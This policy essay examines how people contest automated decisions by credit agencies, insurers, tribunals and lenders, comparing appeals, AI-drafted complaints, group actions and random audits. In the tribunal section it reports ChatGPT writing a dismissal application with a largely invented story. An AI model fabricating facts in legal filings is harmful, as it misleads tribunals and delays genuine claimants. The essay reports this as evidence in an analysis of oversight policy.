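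The CFPB now makes people who open an online account verify their email address and phone number, and warns them to dispute errors with the credit agency before complaining. The warnings went live in February, and the Consumer Federation of America (2026) objects that they appear even before complaints about mortgages or debt collection. The National Consumer Law Center says in *New Actions Targeted at Discouraging People from Challenging the Big Three* that the CFPB offered no evidence of widespread abuse and is deliberately creating barriers.

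Identity checks seem a fair response to companies that file in other people's names. The "dispute first" warning is harder to defend, because in 88% of credit reporting complaints, people said they had already tried to resolve the problem with the company. But the rates in companies' own records are different.

### AI tools that draft appeals

AI can do much of a claims firm's work at very little cost. Services such as Claimable and Counterforce Health use the denial letter and medical details a patient supplies to draft appeals for Americans whose insurers have refused to pay for care. A general chatbot can do much the same.

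By reducing the work involved, AI tools make it worthwhile to challenge a decision with a lower chance of winning. Irena's five-hour challenge was worthwhile only if she had at least a 37.5% chance of winning. If AI cuts the work to one hour, a 7.5% chance is enough. Many people with good cases who would have given up will now file, but so will many with poor cases.

AI tools can write very good letters asking insurers to approve treatment. *AI-Generated Prior Authorization Letters* (2026) tested three commercial models on 45 scenarios that doctors had validated. All three scored above 97% on average, and the study detected no invented clinical facts. The models were weaker on administrative details, which often have to come from other records. The study did not measure whether insurers approved the treatment. A better letter may not help much, since *Health Insurance Coverage Rule Interpretation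 Corpus* (2025) reports that some reviewers of insurance appeals give letters little attention.

There seems to be no independent trial of whether people win more appeals with these tools, and a success rate from a tool's maker can't replace one. An advertised success rate of 80% would be no better than the rate across Medicare Advantage in 2024, but more than double the rate on HealthCare.gov. The tool's users might also have unusually strong cases, or be more likely to report a win than a loss.

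The closest evidence on whether AI tools help people win comes from complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Shin and Kim (2023) estimated that the share written with AI rose from almost nothing to about 5% after the release of ChatGPT, according to *Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM* (2025). These complaints won relief more often than others, but later accounts disagree about the size of the gap. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) gives success rates of 56% with AI and 37% without, while *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) gives 42.9% and 36.4%. Either gap could exist because early ChatGPT users had stronger cases or were more persistent.

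Shin and Kim also ran an experiment in which ChatGPT rewrote real complaints. Participants rated the complainants' chances of compensation at 3.5 out of 7 after rewriting, up from 2.8. The experiment is better evidence that the writing itself matters, but the participants weren't handling complaints for a bank. The advantage could also shrink once most complaints are equally polished.

*The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (2025) analysed 687,241 complaint texts from the CFPB's public database. Such research is about to get harder. In August 2026 the CFPB said it would stop publishing the texts because they are one-sided, as Berry (2026) reports in *CFPB will no longer publish consumer complaint narratives*.

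### DoNotPay's "robot lawyer"

DoNotPay sold subscriptions to what it called "the world's first robot lawyer", at one point for $36 every two months. It promised "ironclad" letters demanding payment and help with suing in small claims court. According to the FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of DoNotPay, Inc*, its chatbot asked someone suing over an assault for only a short phrase describing what had happened, gave the same irrelevant reply to any further question, and then produced a half-page letter.

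The FTC alleged that DoNotPay had never tested whether its legal features worked like a human lawyer, and had not used lawyers to check their quality. Its website quoted praise that seemed to come from the Los Angeles Times but came from a high-school student's opinion piece on a site where the newspaper lets young people publish their own work.

In January 2025, the FTC approved a final order requiring DoNotPay to pay $193,000 and tell people who subscribed between 2021 and 2023 about the settlement. The company may not advertise that its service performs like a real lawyer unless it has enough evidence to support the claim.

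Current AI models write far better letters than the ones in the complaint against DoNotPay, so the case is not evidence that AI drafts badly now. But customers can still rarely judge a legal letter before they rely on it. A subscription also works like an advance fee, since DoNotPay earned its $36 whether or not the letter succeeded.

### AI-written complaints at tribunals and ombudsmen

Public bodies in several countries report a surge in AI-written complaints. Most of these complaints are about decisions by officials, employers or landlords, and the figures don't show whether software had any part in those decisions.

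Australia's Fair Work Commission, which handles disputes between workers and employers, received 44,039 applications in the ten months to April 2026, or about 4,400 a month, 20% more than in the previous financial year. The Commission expects its total workload to have grown by over 70% in three years, according to its *General Manager statement* (2026). QLS Proctor's *Fair Work Commission President reveals ‘perfect storm’ as AI, funding cuts hit* (2026) reports that the Commission must meanwhile cut its budget by about 11%.

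The Commission's president, Justice Adam Hatcher, says AI is the main cause, calling this "the only reasonable inference", according to iTnews' *Fair Work Commission bogged down by AI filings*. As a test, Hatcher told ChatGPT he had been dismissed and gave it a few facts. In under ten minutes it wrote an application and a witness statement with a largely invented story, and suggested he could expect $15,000 to $40,000, Dynamic Business reports.

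*Drowning in dismissal claims* (Shannon and Rothfield, 2026) reports early research by the Commission suggesting that 40% to 50% of applicants in dismissal cases use AI. Many of these people would have filed without it, so the figure doesn't show how many applications AI caused. The general manager's statement also mentions several large cases and about 1,400 rulings that a court decision made necessary.

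Schmitz and colleagues report that some German social courts, which hear benefit disputes, attribute most of a 55% rise in cases in 2025 to AI. Some submissions were more than 4,000 pages long. Schmitz and colleagues found no evidence that claimants had become more likely to win. In Britain, complaints to the Property Ombudsman were over 50% higher in the first half of 2026 than in the same period of 2024. In *Property complaints surge 50% as AI reshapes disputes*, Loc (2026) attributes the rise to housing reform and greater awareness of rights as well as AI. New Zealand's Tenancy Tribunal and Australia's financial complaints authority report similar patterns, according to The Next Web's *Australia’s workplace tribunal says AI-assisted claims have helped drive a 70% workload*.

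Schmitz and colleagues collected 84 surges in 11 jurisdictions that officials or other credible sources had linked to AI. Submissions became longer or more complex in 90% of them and more numerous in 60%. The collection can't show how much of the increase AI caused, because it includes only surges already linked to AI, and some of the increases began before ChatGPT existed.

None of these figures shows that more people are winning.

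### When a review body can't keep up

If a dispute body could decide 1,000 cases a month and AI raised the number it received from 800 to 4,000, its backlog would grow by 3,000 cases a month. After a year, 36,000 cases would be waiting, and anyone who filed then would wait three years.

If half of the original 800 monthly cases were good and 40% of the 4,000 are, the number of people filing good cases each month has quadrupled from 400 to 1,600. But only 400 of the 1,000 cases that the body now decides each month are good. That is the same number as before, so no more wronged people are winning.

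The table compares some possible responses, using invented but fairly generous assumptions.

| Response | Monthly change in backlog | Good cases lost each month |
|---|---|---|
| None | +3,000 | None, but the wait keeps growing |
| A fee that deters three-quarters of people, whatever their case | 0 | 1,200 |
| A filter that rejects 80% of bad cases and 10% of good ones | +920 | 160 |
| Software that decides 3,000 cases with 95% accuracy | 0 | 60 |
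| Preventing three-quarters of the original errors | +1,800 | None |
| Preventing those errors and using the filter | −160 | 40 |

Fees are quick to introduce, and Australia has considered bringing them back for freedom of information requests, but they deter poor people most. It would be fairer to charge the organisation whose decision is in dispute, as happens with platforms in the EU. The fees from 3,000 extra cases could then pay for more reviewers, although training them would take time.

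Tribunals can also filter claims without software. Since 20 October 2026, the Fair Work Commission has required people to disclose their use of AI and check what it wrote, according to *Mopping up AI Slop* (Elachi, Kondilios and Bechara, 2026). This rule may discourage invented stories, but it doesn't stop honest people from filing weak cases. The Commission is also testing a scheme in which staff aim to contact both sides within 14 days and try to settle the dispute informally. Early results suggest that this can end many cases quickly.

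Automated review looks best in the table if the software really is 95% accurate, but a person who appealed to escape a computer's decision gets another one. It could also favor well-written appeals over stronger ones. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026) examines whether the wording of a bank complaint affects how AI models decide it when the facts are the same. It would be safer to let software grant obvious appeals and send every likely refusal to a person. Governments responded with AI tools in 21 of the 84 surges that Schmitz and colleagues studied, mostly for a single step such as detecting fake medical certificates.

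Preventing errors is the only response that also helps people who never file. In the example, combining it with the filter lets the body start reducing its backlog. Prevention alone isn't enough, because 2,400 people a month still file bad cases.

### Is cheap filing worth the strain?

Queues were short under the old system partly because filing was so exhausting that people gave up. Someone who gave up on a five-hour form may have had a better case than someone who finished it, so the difficulty of filing was a poor way to choose whom to help. If AI removes that difficulty, some of the new backlog will be injustices that used to go unrecorded. That is a strong argument for making filing easier, even if it makes tribunals' work harder.

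But a long queue is also unfair, and it hurts people with urgent cases most. A worker who needs her job back can't wait three years while a tribunal reads thousands of invented witness statements. Easier filing also doesn't help someone who doesn't know that anything is wrong. An AI agent that regularly checked Irena's credit file might find the stranger's debt before she applied for a loan, but the surges that Schmitz and colleagues collected came almost entirely from people using AI to write text.

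The strain should matter less where the organisation that made the decision has to pay for the review. If AI increased appeals on HealthCare.gov fivefold, insurers would have to review about 1.3 million denials a year instead of 263,000, which is still only about 1.5% of all their denials. Insurers could reduce the cost by making fewer mistakes. But they could also use AI to reject appeals as easily as patients use it to write them, which would make external review more important.

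## How should accountability be designed if few people complain?

Making complaints easier to file helps people who already suspect a mistake. To help those who don't, the law has to give the work of finding errors to someone else. Legal scholars disagree about how much of this work to shift and whether it should go to organisations that represent groups, to decision-makers or to regulators.

### The case for an individual right

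American proposals for regulating AI have mostly focused on whole systems, using measures such as audits and impact assessments. In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) argue that individuals should also have a right to contest decisions. They would model it on due process, the principle that the state must give people notice and a hearing before it takes something away from them.

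The best argument for such a right is about dignity and doesn't depend on how many people use it. A disabled woman who loses a third of her home care deserves a reason and a hearing, even if an audit shows that the software is right 99% of the time. The right to a criminal defence lawyer is likewise worth keeping even though few people ever need one.

Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine* notes that individual challenges can also expose faults that affect many others. In 2020 an American woman over 55 applied to the tutoring company iTutorGroup and was immediately rejected. When she applied again with a later birth date and otherwise identical details, the company offered her an interview. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law, sued on behalf of more than 200 applicants whom the company's software had rejected because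 of their age. The company settled for $365,000 in 2023. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) attributes the result to the EEOC's ability to compare outcomes across applicants, but the agency also needed the lead that the woman supplied.

The wording of the right to contest a decision also matters. Kaminski and Urban distinguish four models, based on whether the law sets detailed rules or a general standard and whether it emphasises procedure or substantive rights. Article 22 of the GDPR gives little detail beyond the right to contest the decision. American law on credit card bills is much more specific. If a cardholder disputes a charge in writing within 60 days, the card company must resolve the dispute within two billing cycles and may not try to collect the disputed amount in the meantime. Delay therefore costs the company money, whereas in Irena's case only she is worse off if the answer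 is slow.

### The case against relying on it

Edwards and Veale (2018), in *Enslaving the Algorithm*, object that a right to an explanation puts the burden on the people least able to carry it. They say that mainly journalists and insiders use data requests effectively, because they know how a company organises its data. Bias may be visible only in the combined results for all users, and an explanation often arrives too late to help the person who asked. They warn of a "transparency fallacy", in which the right becomes an empty formality, like clicking "accept" on a privacy policy, while lawmakers believe they have solved the problem.

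Solove (2023), in *The Limitations of Privacy Rights*, makes a similar argument about data rights in general. He compares relying on them to giving someone a dagger to fight an army, and thinks they should be secondary to duties on organisations. His credit scoring example fits Irena well. American law lets people correct their credit files but gives them no say in how the formula scores them. He also worries that when rights fail, organisations can blame individuals for not caring enough to use them.

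The use rates support the complaint about burden. The GDPR right is also limited to "solely automated" decisions. A Bank of England survey cited by the ICO found that only 2% of automated decision-making uses in British finance are fully autonomous.

The claim that weak rights discourage better laws has less support. The EU adopted the GDPR's individual rights and then added the AI Act and the Platform Work Directive, so its lawmakers evidently didn't think those rights were enough. American credit reporting fits the claim better, because people have had rights over their files since 1970 and the scoring companies still largely choose their own formulas.

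None of these scholars wants to abolish individual rights, so they mostly differ over emphasis. The one real conflict is between dignity and accuracy. Kaminski acknowledges, in a passage Solove quotes, that adding a human might respect people's dignity but make the whole system less accurate. Suppose software refuses 1,000 people and 50 of the refusals are wrong. A reviewer reverses 30 of the 50 but also wrongly approves 40 of the other 950, so the number of mistakes rises from 50 to 60. That may still be an improvement for a benefits agency, because paying someone 500 euros in error usually does less harm than leaving someone else with nothing to live on. It may not be an improvement for a lender, whose wrong approvals are loans that people can't repay.

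### Groups, and duties before anyone is harmed

Discrimination affects whole groups, so Edwards and Veale think representative organisations are often better placed to challenge it than individuals. They point to the British "super-complaint", which lets designated consumer organisations raise a problem with a regulator on behalf of everyone affected. In 2005 the charity Citizens Advice used one to challenge payment protection insurance, years before most customers knew that banks had mis-sold it to them.

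Kaminski and Malgieri propose in *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance* that groups should have their own right to contest AI systems. A tenants' association could then object to screening software itself, without first finding a tenant the software had rejected. Deciding who speaks for the group would be difficult. Older and younger tenants might want different things from the software, and they may not have chosen the association to represent them.

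The case for duties before deployment is even stronger, because a fault that a company fixes before launch harms nobody, including people who would never have complained. Article 35 of the GDPR already requires an impact assessment for processing that is likely to create a high risk. If the risk stays high despite the company's precautions, the company must consult the regulator before it starts processing. Edwards and Veale expect the assessment requirement to cover many machine learning systems, though companies don't have to publish the assessments.

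A duty to assess an automated system before launch can be useless if the assessment stays secret. In 2014 the Australian government's own test showed that income averaging was unreliable, but the government still launched Robodebt, which relied on this method. Someone outside the organisation needs to read the assessment and have the power to stop or delay the launch. Private certification is a poor substitute, because certifiers depend on fees from the companies they certify. Edwards and Veale give the example of TrustE, a privacy seal scheme with a long record of overlooking its members' data breaches.

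Tests before launch also can't reveal every problem. A scoring model that worked well last year may fail when a phone company starts sending faulty records to the credit agency. Somebody has to keep checking, and individual complaints may be the earliest warning.

### Contestability by design

Some researchers want designers to make systems easy to challenge from the start. *Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) reviews several versions of this idea. Almada, a legal scholar, proposes involving a representative sample of affected people in the design, to find risks early and reduce the need for challenges later. Hirsch and colleagues worked on software that evaluates psychotherapists. They recommend testing its accuracy, training therapists to use it, letting them trace a score back to its source, and monitoring the software for recurring faults.

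The therapists were experts in the work that the software judged, which makes them unusual. Irena knows nothing about credit scoring and will use the bank's form once. There is also little agreement on what contestability requires. Lyons and colleagues analysed 65 submissions to an Australian government consultation and found that people agreed it should protect individuals but disagreed about what it is. Most of the submissions came from academics and companies, so they don't show what affected people want.

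The same three researchers take a more practical idea from Australian administrative law in *Designing for Contestation*. Good practice for government offices there is to warn a person about a likely adverse decision and let her respond first. Before refusing Irena, her bank could show her the unpaid phone bill of 1,900 euros on its website and ask whether it was hers. She would click "no", and an employee would check. She wouldn't need to know about the GDPR, find the credit agency or write an appeal.

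Some applicants would falsely deny their debts, so the bank would have to verify the answers, but it could ask only about entries that change the result. The method is less effective against a bad formula, because Irena can't tell whether the bank has given her age or postcode too much weight. There seems to be no trial of the method on real refusals, though it's cheap enough for a bank to run one.

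Colorado is now deciding how detailed such information must be. The state has replaced its 2024 AI Act with a new law on automated decisions, and published draft rules in October 2026. Contestability's *Making review rights usable* summarises graduate student Kerry Thornhill's comment on the draft. Thornhill wants employers to give specific reasons, such as four recorded months of relevant experience when the job required twelve, rather than a category such as "employment information". Thornhill also asks for protection from avoidable harm while a review is pending. Colorado hasn't adopted either proposal.

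### What each measure repairs

Stewart identifies five ways a challenge can fail. A person may get no reason, or a reason she can't test. She may have evidence but nowhere to take it, or the appeal body may have no clear standards. Or she may win and see nothing change. In Stewart's collection of legal cases from 2012 to 2025, people who obtained evidence about the system succeeded in 101 of 109 resolved cases, and those who obtained none succeeded in one of 11.

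That gap exaggerates the value of evidence, as Stewart largely accepts. Strong cases attract good lawyers, who then get the evidence. Stewart also coded all the cases alone, and counted plaintiffs as having partial access if they could make a specific, testable claim about the software, which people with strong cases are more likely to do. Still, Stewart sensibly proposes letting people test a system with altered inputs before they have to sue.

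A list drawn from lawsuits also leaves out the people who never noticed a problem. The table includes measures for them.

| Measure | Failure it repairs | Existing example | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice with reasons and a one-step appeal | People don't know what to challenge or how | Internal complaints on EU platforms | Low for each refusal |
| Automatic second review | People never ask for a review | External review of upheld Medicare Advantage denials | Staff time for every case |
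| Funded advisers | People know their rights but can't manage alone | Legal aid | Moderate for each client |
| Standing for organisations | No individual can see or afford to prove the pattern | British super-complaints | High for each case, low for each person if it succeeds |
| Random checks of unchallenged decisions | Nobody knows how many decisions are wrong | American unemployment insurance | Depends on the size of the sample |
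| Correction of all similar cases | One person's win leaves everyone else's decision in place | Michigan's review of its fraud findings | Potentially large, but mostly money already owed |
| Published use and overturn rates | Outsiders can't tell whether appeals work | Medicare Advantage | Low if records exist |

No study seems to have compared all seven in one setting, so the evidence for each comes from a different place.

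The food benefit trial and the low use rate on EU platforms suggest that better notice and easier forms help only a minority. France requires public bodies that use algorithms to tell people, on request, what data they used and how they weighted it in the person's case. That information is useful, but people still have to take the first step to get it.

Automatic review doesn't depend on anyone asking for it. Medicare Advantage's system is only partly automatic, because the automatic stage begins after someone has appealed to the insurer and lost. But it is possible to review decisions in bulk without waiting for appeals. American law requires the Social Security Administration to review at least half of the disability insurance awards that state offices make. It sets no similar quota for refusals, so it does more to protect the budget than applicants.

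Lyons and colleagues ask whether a second review by software would simply reach the same decision as the first. It probably would if it used the same data. A second review is more useful if it starts with a different source, such as the phone company's own record of Irena's supposed debt.

The evidence for advisers is mixed. Practical help got many more people to claim food benefits, but offering a student representative made no clear difference to people who had already appealed over unemployment benefits. So money for advisers is probably best spent on helping people who wouldn't otherwise file.

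Organisations have achieved some of the largest results, but nobody has counted the cases they lost or never started. In Houston, a union and several teachers challenged software that rated teachers' performance. The supplier kept its method secret, so the teachers couldn't check ratings that might cost them their jobs. A court accepted that this raised a serious due process problem. The union had members, lawyers and a reason to continue even if one teacher gave up.

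Publishing how often people appeal and how often decisions are overturned lets outsiders compare organisations, as with Kaiser and CVS Health. The figures should at least include the number of decisions and appeals. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) argues that such reports should also show how challenges change an organisation's rules over time. There's little evidence that publication alone reduces errors.

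### Checking decisions that nobody challenged

American unemployment insurance is a good working example of random checks. Every week, state agencies draw random samples of paid and denied claims, and independent state investigators audit them, according to the U.S. Department of Labor. The investigators review the file and gather new facts, including through interviews. Each state must check at least 150 denials a year in each of three categories: too little past income, the reason for leaving the last job, and other matters such as not looking for work. The program's figures don't show how automated the denials were.

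O'Rourke (2025) reports in *Workers Denied* that between 9% and 19% of denials over the past ten years were improper. In 2023, investigators checked 7,469 of about 1.43 million denials for insufficient income, or roughly one in 190. They found that 11.3% were improper, which implies that about 161,000 people were improperly denied. The programme also calculates a separate rate excluding denials corrected before the check, to show how many errors the appeal system missed.

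State results are less precise. Georgia's rate for these denials was 34.8%, but this is based on only 146 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 27% to 43%. Even the low end is more than twice the national rate, which is enough to justify an investigation.

The checks also help to find the causes of errors. Many states let people who earned too little in the usual one-year period qualify based on more recent wages. In states with this rule, only 39% of people denied for insufficient income had received a decision on whether they qualified that way. An agency could run this calculation for everyone without waiting for appeals. This wouldn't always change the result. In California, mishandling this rule caused nearly three-quarters of the errors in these denials, but those people still didn't qualify.

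A check doesn't correct anything by itself. Despite careful measurement, the national rates have not clearly fallen since 2011, and have mostly stayed between 10% and 15% apart from some jumps around the pandemic.

The Medicare Advantage audit had more visible consequences. Its results imply nearly 85,000 wrongly denied authorisations over a year, according to the Texas Medical Association's *Medicare Advantage Plans Wrongly Denied Prior Auth, Payment Requests, Fed Report Shows*. A federal rule later restricted the clinical criteria behind many of these denials.

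Random checks work less well for predictions than for facts. An auditor can establish that a debt isn't Irena's, but not whether she would have repaid a loan she never got. Solove cites the writer Cathy O'Neil's point that organisations often don't collect data on the people their algorithms misjudge. A lender could collect it by approving a small random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse and recording who repaid. Some would default, and the lender should treat those losses as a cost of testing its model.

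### A worked comparison

Suppose a lender's software refuses 100,000 people in a year, and 10,000 of the refusals are wrong. If 3% of the wrongly refused people appeal and win, the lender corrects 300 mistakes. If advisers raise that share to 12%, it corrects 1,200.

Now suppose an auditor checks 1,000 refusals at random and finds that 100 are wrong. The margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.1 × 0.9 / 1,000) = 0.019,

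so the true error rate is probably between about 8% and 12%. The margin would be almost the same for ten million refusals, which makes random checks cheap for large organisations. They are less precise about small groups. If only 100 of the 1,000 files concern older applicants, the margin for them is about six points, and the auditor should deliberately check more of their files.

If half of the errors share one cause, about 50 of the 100 errors in the sample will come from it. The lender can then fix the fault, search all 100,000 refusals for the same problem, and correct the 5,000 mistakes it caused.

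This cost comparison uses invented figures and leaves out the loans themselves. Reviewing a file costs 40 euros, an adviser's help costs 60 euros, and finding and repairing the shared fault costs 100,000 euros. A full second review catches 60% of the errors. People whom the lender rightly refused also appeal, so only one appeal in five succeeds, with or without an adviser.

| Approach | Mistakes corrected | Total cost in euros | Cost per correction in euros |
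|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 appeals without help | 300 | 60,000 | 200 |
| 6,000 appeals with advisers | 1,200 | 600,000 | 500 |
| Random check, correcting only the sampled cases | About 100 | 40,000 | 400 |
| Random check, then correction of all cases with the shared fault | About 5,000 | 140,000 | 28 |
| The same, followed by advisers for the remaining cases | About 5,600 | 680,000 | About 120 |
| Human review of all 100,000 refusals | 6,000 | 4,000,000 | About 670 |

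Correcting similar cases is by far the cheapest option here, but only because of the assumption that one fault caused half of the errors. If it caused 5%, the same work would correct 500 mistakes at 280 euros each. If every error had a different cause, there would be no similar cases to correct. Real systems vary in how many errors share a cause. Averaging caused a very large share of Robodebt's false debts, whereas the wrong denials in the Medicare audit had several causes.

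Appeals still matter because they are better than random checks at catching rare faults. Suppose a software update wrongly refuses just 50 people. A random check of 1,000 files out of 100,000 has about a 39% chance of including at least one of them. If each of the 50 has a 3% chance of appealing, there is a 78% chance that at least one does. Somebody at the lender still has to recognise from the appeal that a fault is affecting other people. If the 50 people can't tell that anything went wrong, none will appeal, and only the random check can find them.

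This is the best reason to combine the measures. Even the combination in the table leaves about 4,400 people with wrong refusals. A good test before launch could have prevented many more errors. Where a mistake could leave someone without a home or medical care, reviewing every refusal may be worth 670 euros per correction.

### Cost, delay and gaming

Organisations will object to the cost, which is hard to estimate. The ICO calculates that reading its new guidance on automated decisions will cost an organisation about £111, or nearly £5 million across the 44,000 British businesses it believes use such systems. It lists the extra time needed to answer people's requests as a cost but does not estimate it. Small firms that buy the same software could share the cost of random checks, because a regulator could sample refusals from all of them together.

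Stewart argues that finding errors benefits organisations too. That is true of a lender that turns away good customers, but much less true of an insurer, which saves money on every wrong denial that nobody challenges. Insurers therefore need outside checks, with penalties for the errors they find.

More review also takes time, but it need not delay approvals, because only refusals need the extra step. When a decision cuts a benefit someone already receives, the organisation can keep paying it until the review ends. Some people will then have to repay money, a prospect that can frighten people on low incomes, so an agency might waive repayment if the person appealed honestly.

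A bigger risk is that organisations will learn to satisfy each measure without fixing anything. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) sorts institutions' responses to challenges into types, including denying responsibility, downplaying the harm, restricting ways to complain, and making concessions while delaying. A company can lower its published overturn rate by rejecting good appeals, its use rate by hiding the form, and its count of refusals by recording them as "withdrawn applications". Random checks are harder to manipulate if an outside body chooses the files from a complete list of applications, including those that people supposedly abandoned.

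A duty to correct similar cases can lead to disputes over which cases are similar. British financial rules deal with this fairly well. Firms must look for recurring problems in the complaints they receive and consider whether to compensate customers who haven't complained. Banks challenged the regulator's use of this approach for payment protection insurance and lost in court in 2011.

### Regulators who don't act

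Checks do little good if the regulator ignores the results. In 2018 HHS OIG recommended that the federal agency running Medicare monitor insurers' appeal data more closely and tell patients about serious violations. The agency had not carried out these recommendations by March 2022. Edwards and Veale describe European data protection regulators as badly underfunded and short of technical staff.

A law could leave the regulator less discretion. If a random check found that more than, say, 5% of refusals were wrong, the organisation would automatically have to identify the main causes, search for similar cases and report what it had corrected within six months. Any threshold would be somewhat arbitrary, and organisations just below it would avoid these duties. But nobody would have to persuade a busy regulator to open an investigation.

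Publishing the results and letting organisations sue would provide a second route. A consumer group with an official estimate that one refusal in ten was wrong would start from a much stronger position than Victoria Legal Aid did in 2017. The regulator might also act sooner if it knew someone else would go to court.

### The loss of individual voice

If auditors and campaign groups bring most of the challenges to automated decisions, the people affected may have little say in their own cases. A settlement may not cover someone with unusual circumstances. A person who was wrongly refused for a reason that nobody else shares gains nothing when a company corrects other people's cases, so she still needs somewhere to explain what happened to her.

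People may also not want their files reopened. The American checks on unemployment claims record overpayments as well as improper denials, so someone who had accepted a refusal could end up owing money. A law could prevent this by allowing corrections only in the person's favour, except in cases of fraud.

*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* argues that people need a credible second look at a decision from a truly independent reviewer, even if they still disagree with the result. Mass correction doesn't provide that. If an audit had automatically reversed the decision to refuse housing to the woman near Boston, she would have got the same priority with less distress, but she would have understood the decision no better than she did after winning her appeal. An organisation that corrects thousands of cases at once should still tell each person what went wrong and name someone who will listen if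 the correction is also wrong.
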